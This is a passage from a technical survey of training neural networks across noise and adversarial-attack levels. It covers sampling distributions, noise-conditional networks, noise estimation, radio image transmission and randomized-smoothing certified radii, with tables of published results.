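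With all three kinds of noise at their weakest, the specialist reached 34.7 dB, uniform sampling 29.3 dB and the computed distribution 33.4 dB. With all three at their strongest, they reached 21.0, 20.8 and 20.0 dB. Compared with uniform sampling, the computed distribution therefore gained 4.1 dB at the weakest noise and lost 0.8 dB at the strongest. On photographs from a real laser set-up, the network trained with uniform sampling smoothed away detail in some of the least noisy images, leaving them worse than before denoising, while the one trained on the computed distribution improved every image.

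Fine-tuning a general denoiser into each specialist took a quarter to half the time of training from scratch. The main network needed only one run of 50 epochs, because it changed its sampling distribution every ten epochs during that run. For a classifier, an engineer who has already trained specialists to measure the accuracy curve can reuse them here.

A poorly trained specialist distorts the result. In the shrinkage example, suppose that poor training leaves the specialist for σ = 10 with a risk of 55 instead of 50. Every measured gap at σ = 10 is then 5 too small. The algorithm equalises the measured gaps at a = 0.742, where the true gaps are 6.7 at σ = 0 and 11.7 at σ = 10. The 10% error in one specialist's risk has raised the largest true gap from 8.6 to 11.7.

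Even with perfect specialists, equalizing the gap across noise levels can be the wrong aim. If 90% of readings have noise at σ = 10 and the rest are clean, training on p gives an average risk of 47.4, while the minimax estimator's is 53.6, or 13% higher. The minimax estimator is worse on average because it gives up accuracy on the noisy readings to do better on the rare clean ones. Gnansambandam and Chan make the same point about cameras that work in the dark, whose users would gladly give up some quality in bright light.

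They recommend the minimax solution when nothing is known about p, and the limited-gap solution when there is a plausible but uncertain guess. To test the limited-gap solution, they assumed that σ lay between 30 and 50, or between 20 and 30. Training on the assumed range alone gave poor results far outside it. Adding a limit on the gap made results slightly worse inside the range but prevented the worst failures.

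A third option is to keep the minimax algorithm and raise the specialists' target at the levels that matter more. *A Scalable Training Strategy* tried this by adding 3 dB to the target in one part of the band at a time. Compared with uniform sampling, PSNR was 0.09 to 0.26 dB higher in that part and 0.08 to 0.27 dB lower elsewhere.

### Classification and adversarial training

The derivation carries over to adversarial training, as Gnanasambandam and Chan expected. For attacks of size ε, R(f | ε) is the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the duality argument still holds, with the same reservation about neural networks. Accuracy is not convex, so using accuracy gaps in the update is a heuristic.

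Subtracting the specialist's loss keeps all the weight from moving to the top of the band when the attacks are of one kind at several sizes. The loss never falls as such an attack grows, so raising the weight wherever the loss itself is highest would turn the method into ordinary adversarial training at the top level.

Raw losses make more sense when the attacks are of different kinds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2 and ℓ2 attacks of size 2.0, giving more weight to whichever caused more loss. A penalty pulled the weights towards equality to keep training stable. Under the stronger of the two attacks on each image, a small fully connected network was 73.4% accurate, compared with 72.2% for equal weights and 69.1% for training on ℓ2 attacks alone. For a convolutional network, the gain over equal weights was 0.5 percentage points.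 Most of the benefit came from training on both kinds of attack, as *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) also found, rather than from adjusting the weights.

Theoretical results support judging a model by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available model for each condition. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves that minimising the largest regret over several data distributions gives a model with small regret on all of them whenever such a model is available. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study linear regression when an adversary can shift the data. In some problems, minimising the worst loss is provably worse than minimising the worst regret, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions.

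Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, avoid specialists in a different way. They minimise the loss under attack subject to a fixed limit ρ on the clean loss. The weight on the clean loss rises while that loss exceeds ρ and falls once it drops below ρ, so the engineer chooses an acceptable clean loss and training determines the weight. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. The table includes their runs with a fixed weight on the clean loss.

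| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| Limit ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Limit ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Limit ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | **51.7%** |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight 0.5 | **86.5%** | 46.8% |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that their strong results depend on adjusting the weight during training. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives higher accuracy than a clean-loss limit of 0.5, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with the limit of 0.8, it is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images and within 0.6 points under attack. However, no fixed weight reaches the 51.7% accuracy under attack of the loosest limit. All the runs with a limit or a fixed weight also use a randomised search for the perturbations, so the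 gain over plain adversarial training has more than one cause. The practical advantage of the limit is that a clean loss is easier to specify in advance than a weight.

A network can also learn from the specialists directly, beyond using their losses as a reference. In *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021), one network learns from specialists for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Its accuracy averaged 58.7% over the three attacks. On clean images and under every kind of attack, it was more accurate than networks trained without such teaching.

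Other recent methods adapt the perturbations to different signals. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) picks attack types more often when training on them brings larger gains in robustness, with a bonus for types it has rarely tried. The types that bring the largest gains are not necessarily those on which the network is furthest behind. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adapts the attack size to the class and derives the sizes that remove a simple classifier's bias between a common and a rare class.

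*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to set the attack size when training agents. Agents trained at a constant size did well only near that size, and agents trained on uniformly drawn sizes coped with a wider range. Adapting the size during training gave the best compromise between robustness to attacks and performance without them.

The adaptive rule that takes the least compute comes from models that generate text by removing noise step by step. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that recent continuous versions of these models need adaptive sampling of noise levels to perform well. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model Jointly With the Latent Space* (2026) samples noise levels in proportion to the slope of the network's loss curve. If half of the rise in loss occurs within one tenth of the band, that tenth gets half of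 the samples. The rule needs no specialists and updates itself during training, but it depends on how quickly the task gets harder, not on how well a network could do at each level. A classifier trained this way could still be much less accurate than a specialist on clean inputs, so its accuracy across noise levels needs checking against at least a few specialists.

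## Networks that are told the noise level or infer it

A better training distribution still leaves one function to cover the whole band, so it moves the compromise without removing it. A conditional network receives the perturbation level as an extra input and therefore holds a family of functions, one for each level. Its training problem is

$$\min_f\;\int R\big(f(\cdot,\sigma)\,|\,\sigma\big)\,\pi(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

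Each level has its own function f(·, σ) in the integral, so a choice made for one level does not constrain the others. For any π that gives every level some weight, the best function at each level is the specialist. In the shrinkage model, the conditional estimator uses the best multiplier for each level, so its gap is zero at every level. With a single multiplier for all levels, the largest gap is at least 8.6 under any training distribution.

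In practice, a conditional network shares nearly all its weights between noise levels, so π matters again, and the result depends on how well a few extra weights can separate the levels. The network also needs the current noise level as an input when it is used, and obtaining that level is often the harder problem.

### How the Threat Conditional Network works

Hou and Liu built their Threat Conditional Network, published in September 2026, by adding small modules to an ordinary image network such as ResNet-18. Each layer of such a network outputs a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. The level ε acts on the channels as follows:

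1. Turn ε into a longer list of numbers, the sines and cosines of 2πωε for many randomly drawn frequencies ω.
2. Pass this list through a small network that computes two numbers for every channel, a scale Γ and a shift B.
3. Multiply each channel by 1 + Γ and add B, so that the layer's output F(x) becomes

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon)$$

4. During training, draw ε from the clean-weighted mixture described earlier, search for the worst change within ε, and supply the same ε to the network when computing the loss.

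The first step, encoding ε as sines and cosines, matters even though ε is already a number. In their experiment with levels from 0 to 0.3, a network given the plain number had 86.4% clean accuracy, 2.0 points higher than an ordinary network trained on uniformly drawn levels. At 0.2 it was 3.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and at 0.3 both were below 4%. The network given sines and cosines had 25.8% accuracy at 0.25, compared with 16.3% for the ordinary network and 23.8% for a network trained only at 0.3.

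The adjustments are small. Hou and Liu list one value of the scale Γ for each of 16 layers, and the largest change between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255 is from 1.025 to 0.989. The scale falls in every layer as ε rises, which damps the network's responses when ε is set for a stronger attack. Individual channels may change more than these per-layer values show. The modules add 4.6% to the 11.17 million weights of ResNet-18 and less than 0.1% to its computation, whereas five specialist networks would need five times the weights.

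### Once-for-all adversarial training

The idea has a forerunner that supplies a different number to the network. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, kept ε at 8/255 and made the network's extra input the weight λ in the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

For each training image they drew λ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and used it both to weight the loss and to scale and shift the network's channels. After training, the user raises λ for more robustness or lowers it for more clean accuracy. The training loss is the average loss when a share λ of inputs is attacked, so λ corresponds to the share q in the earlier threshold calculation. The user can choose λ without knowing which inputs are attacked.

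The first version did not work. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% as λ fell from 1 to 0.1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each channel using running averages of its mean and variance. In separately trained networks, these averages were similar for all λ above zero but very different for λ = 0, so Wang and colleagues gave the network two sets of averages, one for λ = 0 and one for everything else. A single network then ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy at one end to 97.07% and 37.32% at the other, close to the results of networks trained separately at each λ. The network also worked at values of λ absent from training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

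### Results when the level is supplied

The table shows Hou and Liu's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step PGD attack. "True level" means the network receives the attack's ε as its extra input, or 0 for clean images. In each of the next three rows, the extra input is the same for all images.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each level | **95.09%** | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
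| Conditional, true level | 93.85% | **87.46%** | **80.49%** | 66.36% | **45.16%** |
| Conditional, always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | **69.80%** | **45.16%** |
| Conditional, always 1/255 | 92.86% | **87.46%** | 79.48% | 58.06% | 22.16% |
| Conditional, always 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| Ordinary, uniform levels | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |

When told the true noise level, one network beats the specialist curve at every level except zero, where it is 1.24 points behind. But the 93.85% and 45.16% results come from different settings of the network, so a user who cannot tell clean images from attacked ones has to choose a single setting from the middle rows of the table.

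The network still does well when its noise-level input is fixed at 8/255. It beats the specialist trained at 8/255 by 2.1 to 4.1 points at every level, and it beats the ordinary network trained with uniform levels by 6.0 points at 8/255 with about the same clean accuracy. Neither gain requires knowledge of the attack, so both probably come from what the shared weights learned at the other levels. The true level is not always the best one to supply. Under an attack of size 4/255, the network is 3.4 points more accurate with the input set to 8/255 than with the correct value.

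The method also works at levels not used in training. Hou and Liu attacked with ε of 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255 and gave the network 8/255, the next training level up. Its accuracy was 2.7 to 4.0 points higher than the 8/255 specialist's.

### Where it falls short of the specialists

The same comparison is less favourable on other datasets and on the larger WideResNet-28-10. The specialist columns below give the ordinary network's clean accuracy and, for the network trained at 8/255, its accuracy under an attack of that size.

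| Data and network | Clean, specialist | Clean, conditional | 8/255, specialist | 8/255, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.37% | 94.56% | 45.09% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42% | 70.71% | 20.10% | 20.34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.38% | 75.42% | 22.95% | 22.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40% | 54.99% | 36.76% | 34.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 69.84% | 68.48% | 39.61% | 21.82% |

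On Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet, the conditional network loses 17.8 points at 8/255, where even the specialist trained at 4/255 beats it by 11.8 points. With ResNet-18, the conditional network's five accuracies on Tiny ImageNet are all within 1.2 points of the 4/255 specialist's, which suggests that the extra input made little difference and training settled on one compromise for all levels. The cause may be the problem that Wang and colleagues fixed with two sets of averages, since the failure looks similar and Hou and Liu don't describe such a split in their network. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

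The stronger AutoAttack also reverses the comparison at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The conditional ResNet-18 trails its specialist by 6.0 points, and the conditional WideResNet trails by 13.0 points, at 24.47% against 37.51%. The conditional WideResNet also trails at 2/255 and 4/255, and leads only at 1/255. Hou and Liu's own figures contradict their claim that their network matches or surpasses the best specialist under all three attacks.

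In the news-classification test, where TextFooler swaps words, the conditional network beats all the specialists only at level 0.3, with 53.1% against 50.2%. At 0.9 it has 19.8% against 23.3%. Over the six test levels, the specialist trained at 0.9 averages 51.3%, while the conditional network averages 50.8% even though it always receives the true level. Conditioning could add little here because that specialist lost only about a point of clean accuracy.

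### Estimating random noise from the picture

As an earlier section explained, the strength of random noise can usually be estimated from the picture itself. Small patches of a photograph are mostly smooth, so most of the variation among neighbouring pixels is noise, and a simple estimator can measure it. In *Beyond Fixed Inference*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the picture into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and sort the four values in each. For four draws from a standard bell curve, the average difference is 2.06 between the largest and smallest values and 0.59 between the two middle values. Dividing the measured differences by these constants gives two estimates of σ.

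For a block with values 0.40, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.61, the full range gives an estimate of σ of 0.21/2.06 = 0.10, and the middle range gives 0.05/0.59 = 0.085. The full range is more precise, but an edge running through the block inflates it more than the middle range. Duan and colleagues use the full range in a randomly chosen fifth of the blocks and the middle range in the rest, then average the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 768 such blocks if each colour counts separately. If every block were perfectly smooth, the average would typically be within about 3% of the true σ.

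Real texture pushes the estimate up. For a clean picture whose values spread by 0.04 within a typical block, the full-range measure gives σ = 0.02. Estimates are therefore least reliable near level zero. Small errors add little risk, though. In the shrinkage model with a true σ of 5, an estimator that receives σ = 6 has a risk of 20.5, compared with the specialist's 20. If it receives σ = 10, the risk is 31.25.

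The denoiser of Duan and colleagues removes noise in many small steps and uses its estimate of the noise level to choose the starting step, so a nearly clean picture gets fewer steps. On test photographs with σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it reached 25.5 dB, compared with 21.0 dB for the best of four rival methods. They drew the training noise from the same range, so this test does not measure performance on noise stronger than any in training.

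### Denoisers whose output scales with the input

Another approach needs no estimate and does extend outside the training levels. A denoiser f is normalisation-equivariant if changing the contrast and brightness of its input changes its output in the same way:

$$f(ay+b)=a\,f(y)+b\qquad\text{for every } a>0 \text{ and every } b$$

Suppose a training patch has a contrast (standard deviation) of 5 on the 0–255 scale and noise of σ = 10. Multiplying its pixel values by 9 gives a patch with a contrast of 45 and noise of σ = 90, and an equivariant denoiser's output is also multiplied by 9. Training on low-contrast patches at σ = 10 therefore also trains the denoiser for higher-contrast patches at σ = 90, so the variety of contrast in photographs substitutes for a variety of noise levels. The substitution is imperfect because a low-contrast patch scaled up this way may not look like a typical high-contrast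 one.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, make any network normalisation-equivariant with a wrapper. The wrapper subtracts the picture's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs the network, multiplies by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. If the picture y becomes ay + b, its mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation is multiplied by a, so the network receives the same input and the wrapper restores the new contrast and brightness. Saied and Fleuret prove that every normalisation-equivariant function has this form, so the wrapper rules out none of them. It adds no weights and no measurable time on a graphics processor. An earlier approach, which imposes the property on every layer, took 1.6 times as long per training step and excludes standard parts of transformers.

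Each denoiser was trained at one noise level (σ = 10, 25 or 50) and tested over a wide range. A transformer trained at σ = 10 failed badly on images with σ = 90, while the wrapped version of the same network stayed stable. A plain transformer trained at σ = 25 smoothed away detail at σ = 5, while the wrapped one kept the edges. At the training level, the wrapper lowered the PSNR of DnCNN by 0.15 dB at σ = 10 and raised it by 0.05 dB at σ = 50 on one standard set of test images. The simplest way to use this for a classifier is to put a wrapped denoiser in front of it.

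### Attackers and the level

An attacker does not reveal ε and can choose a perturbation that misleads the estimator. The block estimator is easy to mislead in this way. If the attacker adds the same amount to all four pixels of a block, the differences within the block don't change, so neither does the estimate of σ (as long as no value is clipped at 0 or 1). On a CIFAR-10 image, this still leaves the attacker 768 independent changes to choose, down from 3,072. A learned detector is harder to analyse, but an attacker who can compute its gradient can search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector.

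Hou and Liu's network loses much more accuracy when the attack size it receives is too low than when it is too high, so an attacker gains more by hiding an attack than by faking one. If the network receives 0 during an attack of size 8/255, its accuracy is 11.68% instead of 45.16%. If it receives 8/255 for a clean image, clean accuracy falls only from 93.85% to 87.44%.

For a defence that must face an attacker, the relevant accuracies are therefore 87.44% on clean inputs and 45.16% at 8/255, both with the level input fixed at 8/255. The second figure was measured against PGD, and AutoAttack lowers it to 25.28%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their network needs the level as an input, and they leave unknown levels to future work. An earlier section showed that no estimator can remove the problem where the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies.

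An engineer who uses a fixed setting can still choose its value after training, much as with λ in once-for-all training. Of the three constant settings in the table above, 0 gives the highest overall accuracy when fewer than 8.6% of inputs carry an attack of size 8/255, 1/255 is best from 8.6% to 19.1%, and 8/255 is best above 19.1%.

### Radio links, where the receiver measures the noise

In radio transmission, the receiver can measure the noise without using the picture, so the picture's texture does not affect the estimate. The transmitter sends pilot symbols that the receiver knows in advance, and the receiver estimates the noise level from how much the received values scatter around the known ones. With 100 pilot symbols, the estimated noise power is typically within 10% (about 0.4 dB) of the true value.

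In some communication systems, one neural network turns a picture directly into radio symbols and another rebuilds the picture from what arrives. Hong, Park and Kim (2026) report in *A Survey on Robust Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* that training such a system on a mixture of channel conditions generally gives worse results than training it for the actual channel. Because keeping a separate model for every condition is impractical, many designs give a single model the measured signal-to-noise ratio.

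In *Wireless Image Transmission Using Deep Source Channel Coding With Attention Modules* (Xu, Ai and colleagues, 2020), the receiver sends its measurement of the signal-to-noise ratio back to the transmitter so that both networks can use it. After most layers, a module averages each feature channel over the picture, appends the ratio, and uses the result to compute a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each channel. Unlike Γ in Hou and Liu's network, these factors depend on the picture as well as the noise level.

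Xu and colleagues trained one such model on signal-to-noise ratios drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 dB and compared it with ordinary models, each trained at a single ratio of 1, 4, 7, 13 or 19 dB. On CIFAR-10, with the stronger of two compression settings, it beat every ordinary model, even at the ratio that model was trained on. On larger photographs it matched the ordinary models up to 17 dB, but its picture quality was 0.3 dB lower than theirs at higher ratios. When the measured ratio sent back was wrong, its picture quality fell but was still higher than theirs.

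Later systems extend the idea to more complicated channels. A satellite link changes as buildings and trees block the signal, so *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Small Satellite Applications* (Kondrateva, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its network four channel measurements instead of one. This single network performs about as well as several specialised ones and tolerates measurement errors better than the network without the extra inputs. In *DecompJSCC* (2026), the transmitter's network uses the signal-to-noise ratio, and the receiver applies a scale-and-shift correction that depends on it. With 7.5% as many weights devoted to adaptation, the system beat an established adaptive design by 0.64 dB and 1.00 dB on two sets of photographs.

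A conditional network can also blend two sets of weights according to the noise level. In *AirNet*, Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk (2021) transmit an image classifier's weights over a noisy channel, which adds noise to the weights. They train one set of weights for the worst channel in the range and another for the best, and also train mixtures of the two for the levels between. For a range of 0 to 20 dB and a channel at 5 dB, the transmitted weights are three quarters of the first set plus one quarter of the second. A single set of weights trained over the whole range did worse than networks each trained for one noise level, while the blend matched or beat those networks throughout the range. But the accuracy of a blend trained on 0 to 20 dB dropped sharply at −3 dB, so the training range has to include the worst channel the system will meet.

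### Deciding whether to condition on the level

Conditioning is legitimate when the network will receive the level in use in the same way, and with the same errors, as in the test that justified it. Four steps check this for a given use:

1. Name the source of the level, such as pilot signals, a camera's recorded exposure settings or an estimate from the picture. If there is none, choose one fixed setting and report its accuracy at every level.
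2. Ask whether anyone who gains from a mistake can change the reading. An estimate computed from an attacked picture always fails this check.
3. Measure A(s, t), the accuracy when the network receives s and the true level is t, for every pair of levels. Let e(s | t) be how often the source gives s when the truth is t. The accuracy to expect in use is

$$\sum_t p(t)\sum_s e(s\,|\,t)\,A(s,t)$$

If an attacker can influence the reading, the lowest A(s, t) among the readings the attacker can cause should replace the inner average at each attacked level.

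4. Condition on the reading only if this figure beats both the best fixed setting and the best ordinary network.

If half of the inputs to Hou and Liu's network are clean and half carry an attack of size 8/255, its accuracy is 69.5% when it is told the correct attack size for each image and 66.3% when it is always told 8/255. Accuracy falls to 52.8% if the attacker can force a reading of 0. Even with perfect readings on clean images, the source of the readings would have to recognise at least 81% of the attacked images for the network to do better than when it is always told 8/255.

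A radio link passes the second check when its noise comes from weather and distance, but it may fail when someone is jamming it. A jammer who stays silent during the pilot signals and transmits during the picture makes the channel look clean. Certified defences that choose the noise separately for each input face a similar difficulty, which the next section covers.

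## Choosing the noise level for a certified guarantee

A certified radius comes from a proof, so a stronger attack cannot shrink it the way it can lower the accuracy measured in a test. Randomized smoothing is the usual way to obtain a certified radius for networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs. The classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input. The noise level σ of the copies determines how large a radius the method can certify and how much clean accuracy it loses.

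### How a vote gives a radius

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often to copies of x carrying fresh Gaussian noise η:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class A. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

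$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The theorem places no conditions on f, so it holds for a network of any size or design.

To prove it for two classes, suppose an attacker moves x by δ. The noisy copies move too, and the vote for A changes.

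1. The density of copies at a point z after the move, divided by the density there before it, is exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/2σ²). This ratio grows with the distance of z from x in the direction of δ and depends on nothing else about z.
2. All we know about f is that the region it labels A had probability p_A before the move. The region that loses the most votes consists of the points with the smallest ratios, which is everything on one side of a plane at right angles to δ. Any other region with the same starting probability has points with larger ratios in place of some of these, so it keeps more votes.
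3. Before the move, the plane is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from the centre of the cloud. The move brings the centre closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A's share of the votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A alone, since f might have exactly this flat boundary.

For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

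1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise abstain.

If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the candidate class, the bound is about 0.987, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.55. With n = 100,000 copies, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Labelling an ImageNet image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but at σ = 0.25 the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies.

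### The largest radius that sampling can certify

Even a perfect vote certifies only a limited radius. Suppose that all n copies get the same class. If p_A is the true probability of that class, this happens with probability p_Aⁿ, which is below α whenever p_A is below α^(1/n). The best possible lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

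The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies n | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

With 10,000 noisy copies of an input, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1, however good the classifier is. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of copies. Certifying a radius of 4σ, which is 1 at σ = 0.25, takes about 220,000 copies, and the classifier must give them all the same label.

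The ceiling can also be used to check published numbers. The main text of Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for ImageNet at radius 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy. But with the 100,000 copies they used, σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius beyond 1.91. Their appendix has the correct entry, σ = 1.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy.

### What a larger σ costs

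For a linear base classifier, σ makes no difference. If x lies at distance D from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(D/σ), so the formula gives R = σ × D/σ = D. A larger σ lowers that probability by exactly enough to keep R the same. The smoothed classifier also gives the same label as the base classifier for every σ.

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, and heavy noise also destroys information in the image, so whether a larger σ increases an image's certified radius depends on how fast p_A falls as σ grows. An image with p_A = 99% at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. Doubling σ increases the radius only if p_A stays above 87.8%, and quadrupling σ does so only if p_A stays above 72.0%. Once the right class loses its majority, the image counts as an error even without an attack.

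Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small sampling risk α, it is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attacks of that size. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, December 2025). They use n = 10,000 and a base classifier made of a one-step diffusion denoiser, as in Carlini and colleagues' work, followed by a large pretrained image network.

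| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **86.6%** | **57.0%** | 35.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | **38.2%** | **28.6%** | **19.5%** | **11.2%** | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 10.3% | **7.3%** | **4.9%** |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 38.6 points. Only σ = 1.0 certifies any images at radius 2, and it certifies fewer than 5%. The best σ for a given radius is often the smallest one that can certify that radius, except when the radius is very close to that σ's maximum. For example, σ = 0.25 can certify radii only up to 0.80, so certifying an image at radius 0.75 requires nearly all of its noisy copies to receive the same label, and σ = 0.5 does better.

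The threshold formula from the section on measuring costs also applies here. Suppose a share q of inputs carries an attack of ℓ2 length 1 and the rest are clean. Then σ = 0.5 guarantees higher overall accuracy than σ = 0.25 only if q exceeds 13.1/(13.1 + 28.6) = 31%. Below that share, σ = 0.25 has the better guarantee even though it certifies nothing at radius 1, because its clean accuracy is 13.1 points higher.

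Some of the loss at large σ comes from the formula, which assumes that every vote not cast for A goes to a single rival. The full theorem uses the runner-up's probability p_B as well:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

If A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 15%, the simple formula certifies nothing, while this one certifies a radius of 0.46σ. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that this difference matters most at large σ, where votes scatter over many classes. But the procedure has to bound several probabilities at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues instead put the rare classes into one group and divide α by the number of groups.

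### Training the base classifier

In randomized smoothing, the base classifier receives only noisy copies of the image at level σ, which are almost never close to the clean image. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy comes from a vote among the predictions on those copies. The base classifier therefore needs to handle only one noise level, even though the guarantee covers every attack up to the certified radius, and its training batches don't need to include clean images.

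Cohen and colleagues also justify noise training through the loss. The vote depends roughly on the average probability that the network gives the right class over the noisy copies. Suppose that it gives 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. The average probability is 0.5, and its loss, minus the logarithm, is 0.69. Noise training instead minimises the average of the two separate losses, which is 1.20. The average loss is never below the loss of the average probability, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that loss.

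With the smoothing noise held at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell whenever the training noise differed from that level. Training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. These results apply to networks trained at a single noise level. Carlini and colleagues showed with their denoisers that a network that receives the noise level as an input can gain from training on a range that includes σ.

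The training noise has to match the certification noise in shape as well as strength. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained networks on different types of noise and tested them on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. For every type of noise used in testing, the network trained on that same type had the best clean accuracy, apparently because it had learned to remove that particular kind of noise. The paper tried certifying with one type and training on another as a way around the trade-off, because some distributions put more of their mass near zero than a Gaussian of the same σ, so networks might classify images more easily under them.

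The best type of noise depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. Against ℓ2 attacks, other spherically symmetric distributions matched the Gaussian but didn't beat it. Against changes limited in ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, uniform noise was clearly better. It certified 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 18% at a radius of 4, compared with 61% and 3% for the earlier best method, which used Laplace noise. Much of that gain came from training, since image networks learned to classify more accurately under uniform noise than under the other types at the same σ. The advantage disappeared when Yang, Duan and colleagues rotated the noise, which suggests that it depends on how the noise lines up with the pixel grid.

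A denoiser in front of the base classifier creates a subtler mismatch, because its output is not quite a clean image. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the distance between the original and denoised images grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained on clean images therefore becomes less suitable at the noise levels that allow the largest certified radii. They drew noise for each training image, adjusted it by one gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and fine-tuned the classifier on the result. Compared with fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.0, but left it unchanged at 69.6% at radius 0.25. They certified only 500 CIFAR-10 images,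 so a difference of four points could be chance, and their ImageNet results rest on 100 images.

### A different σ for each image

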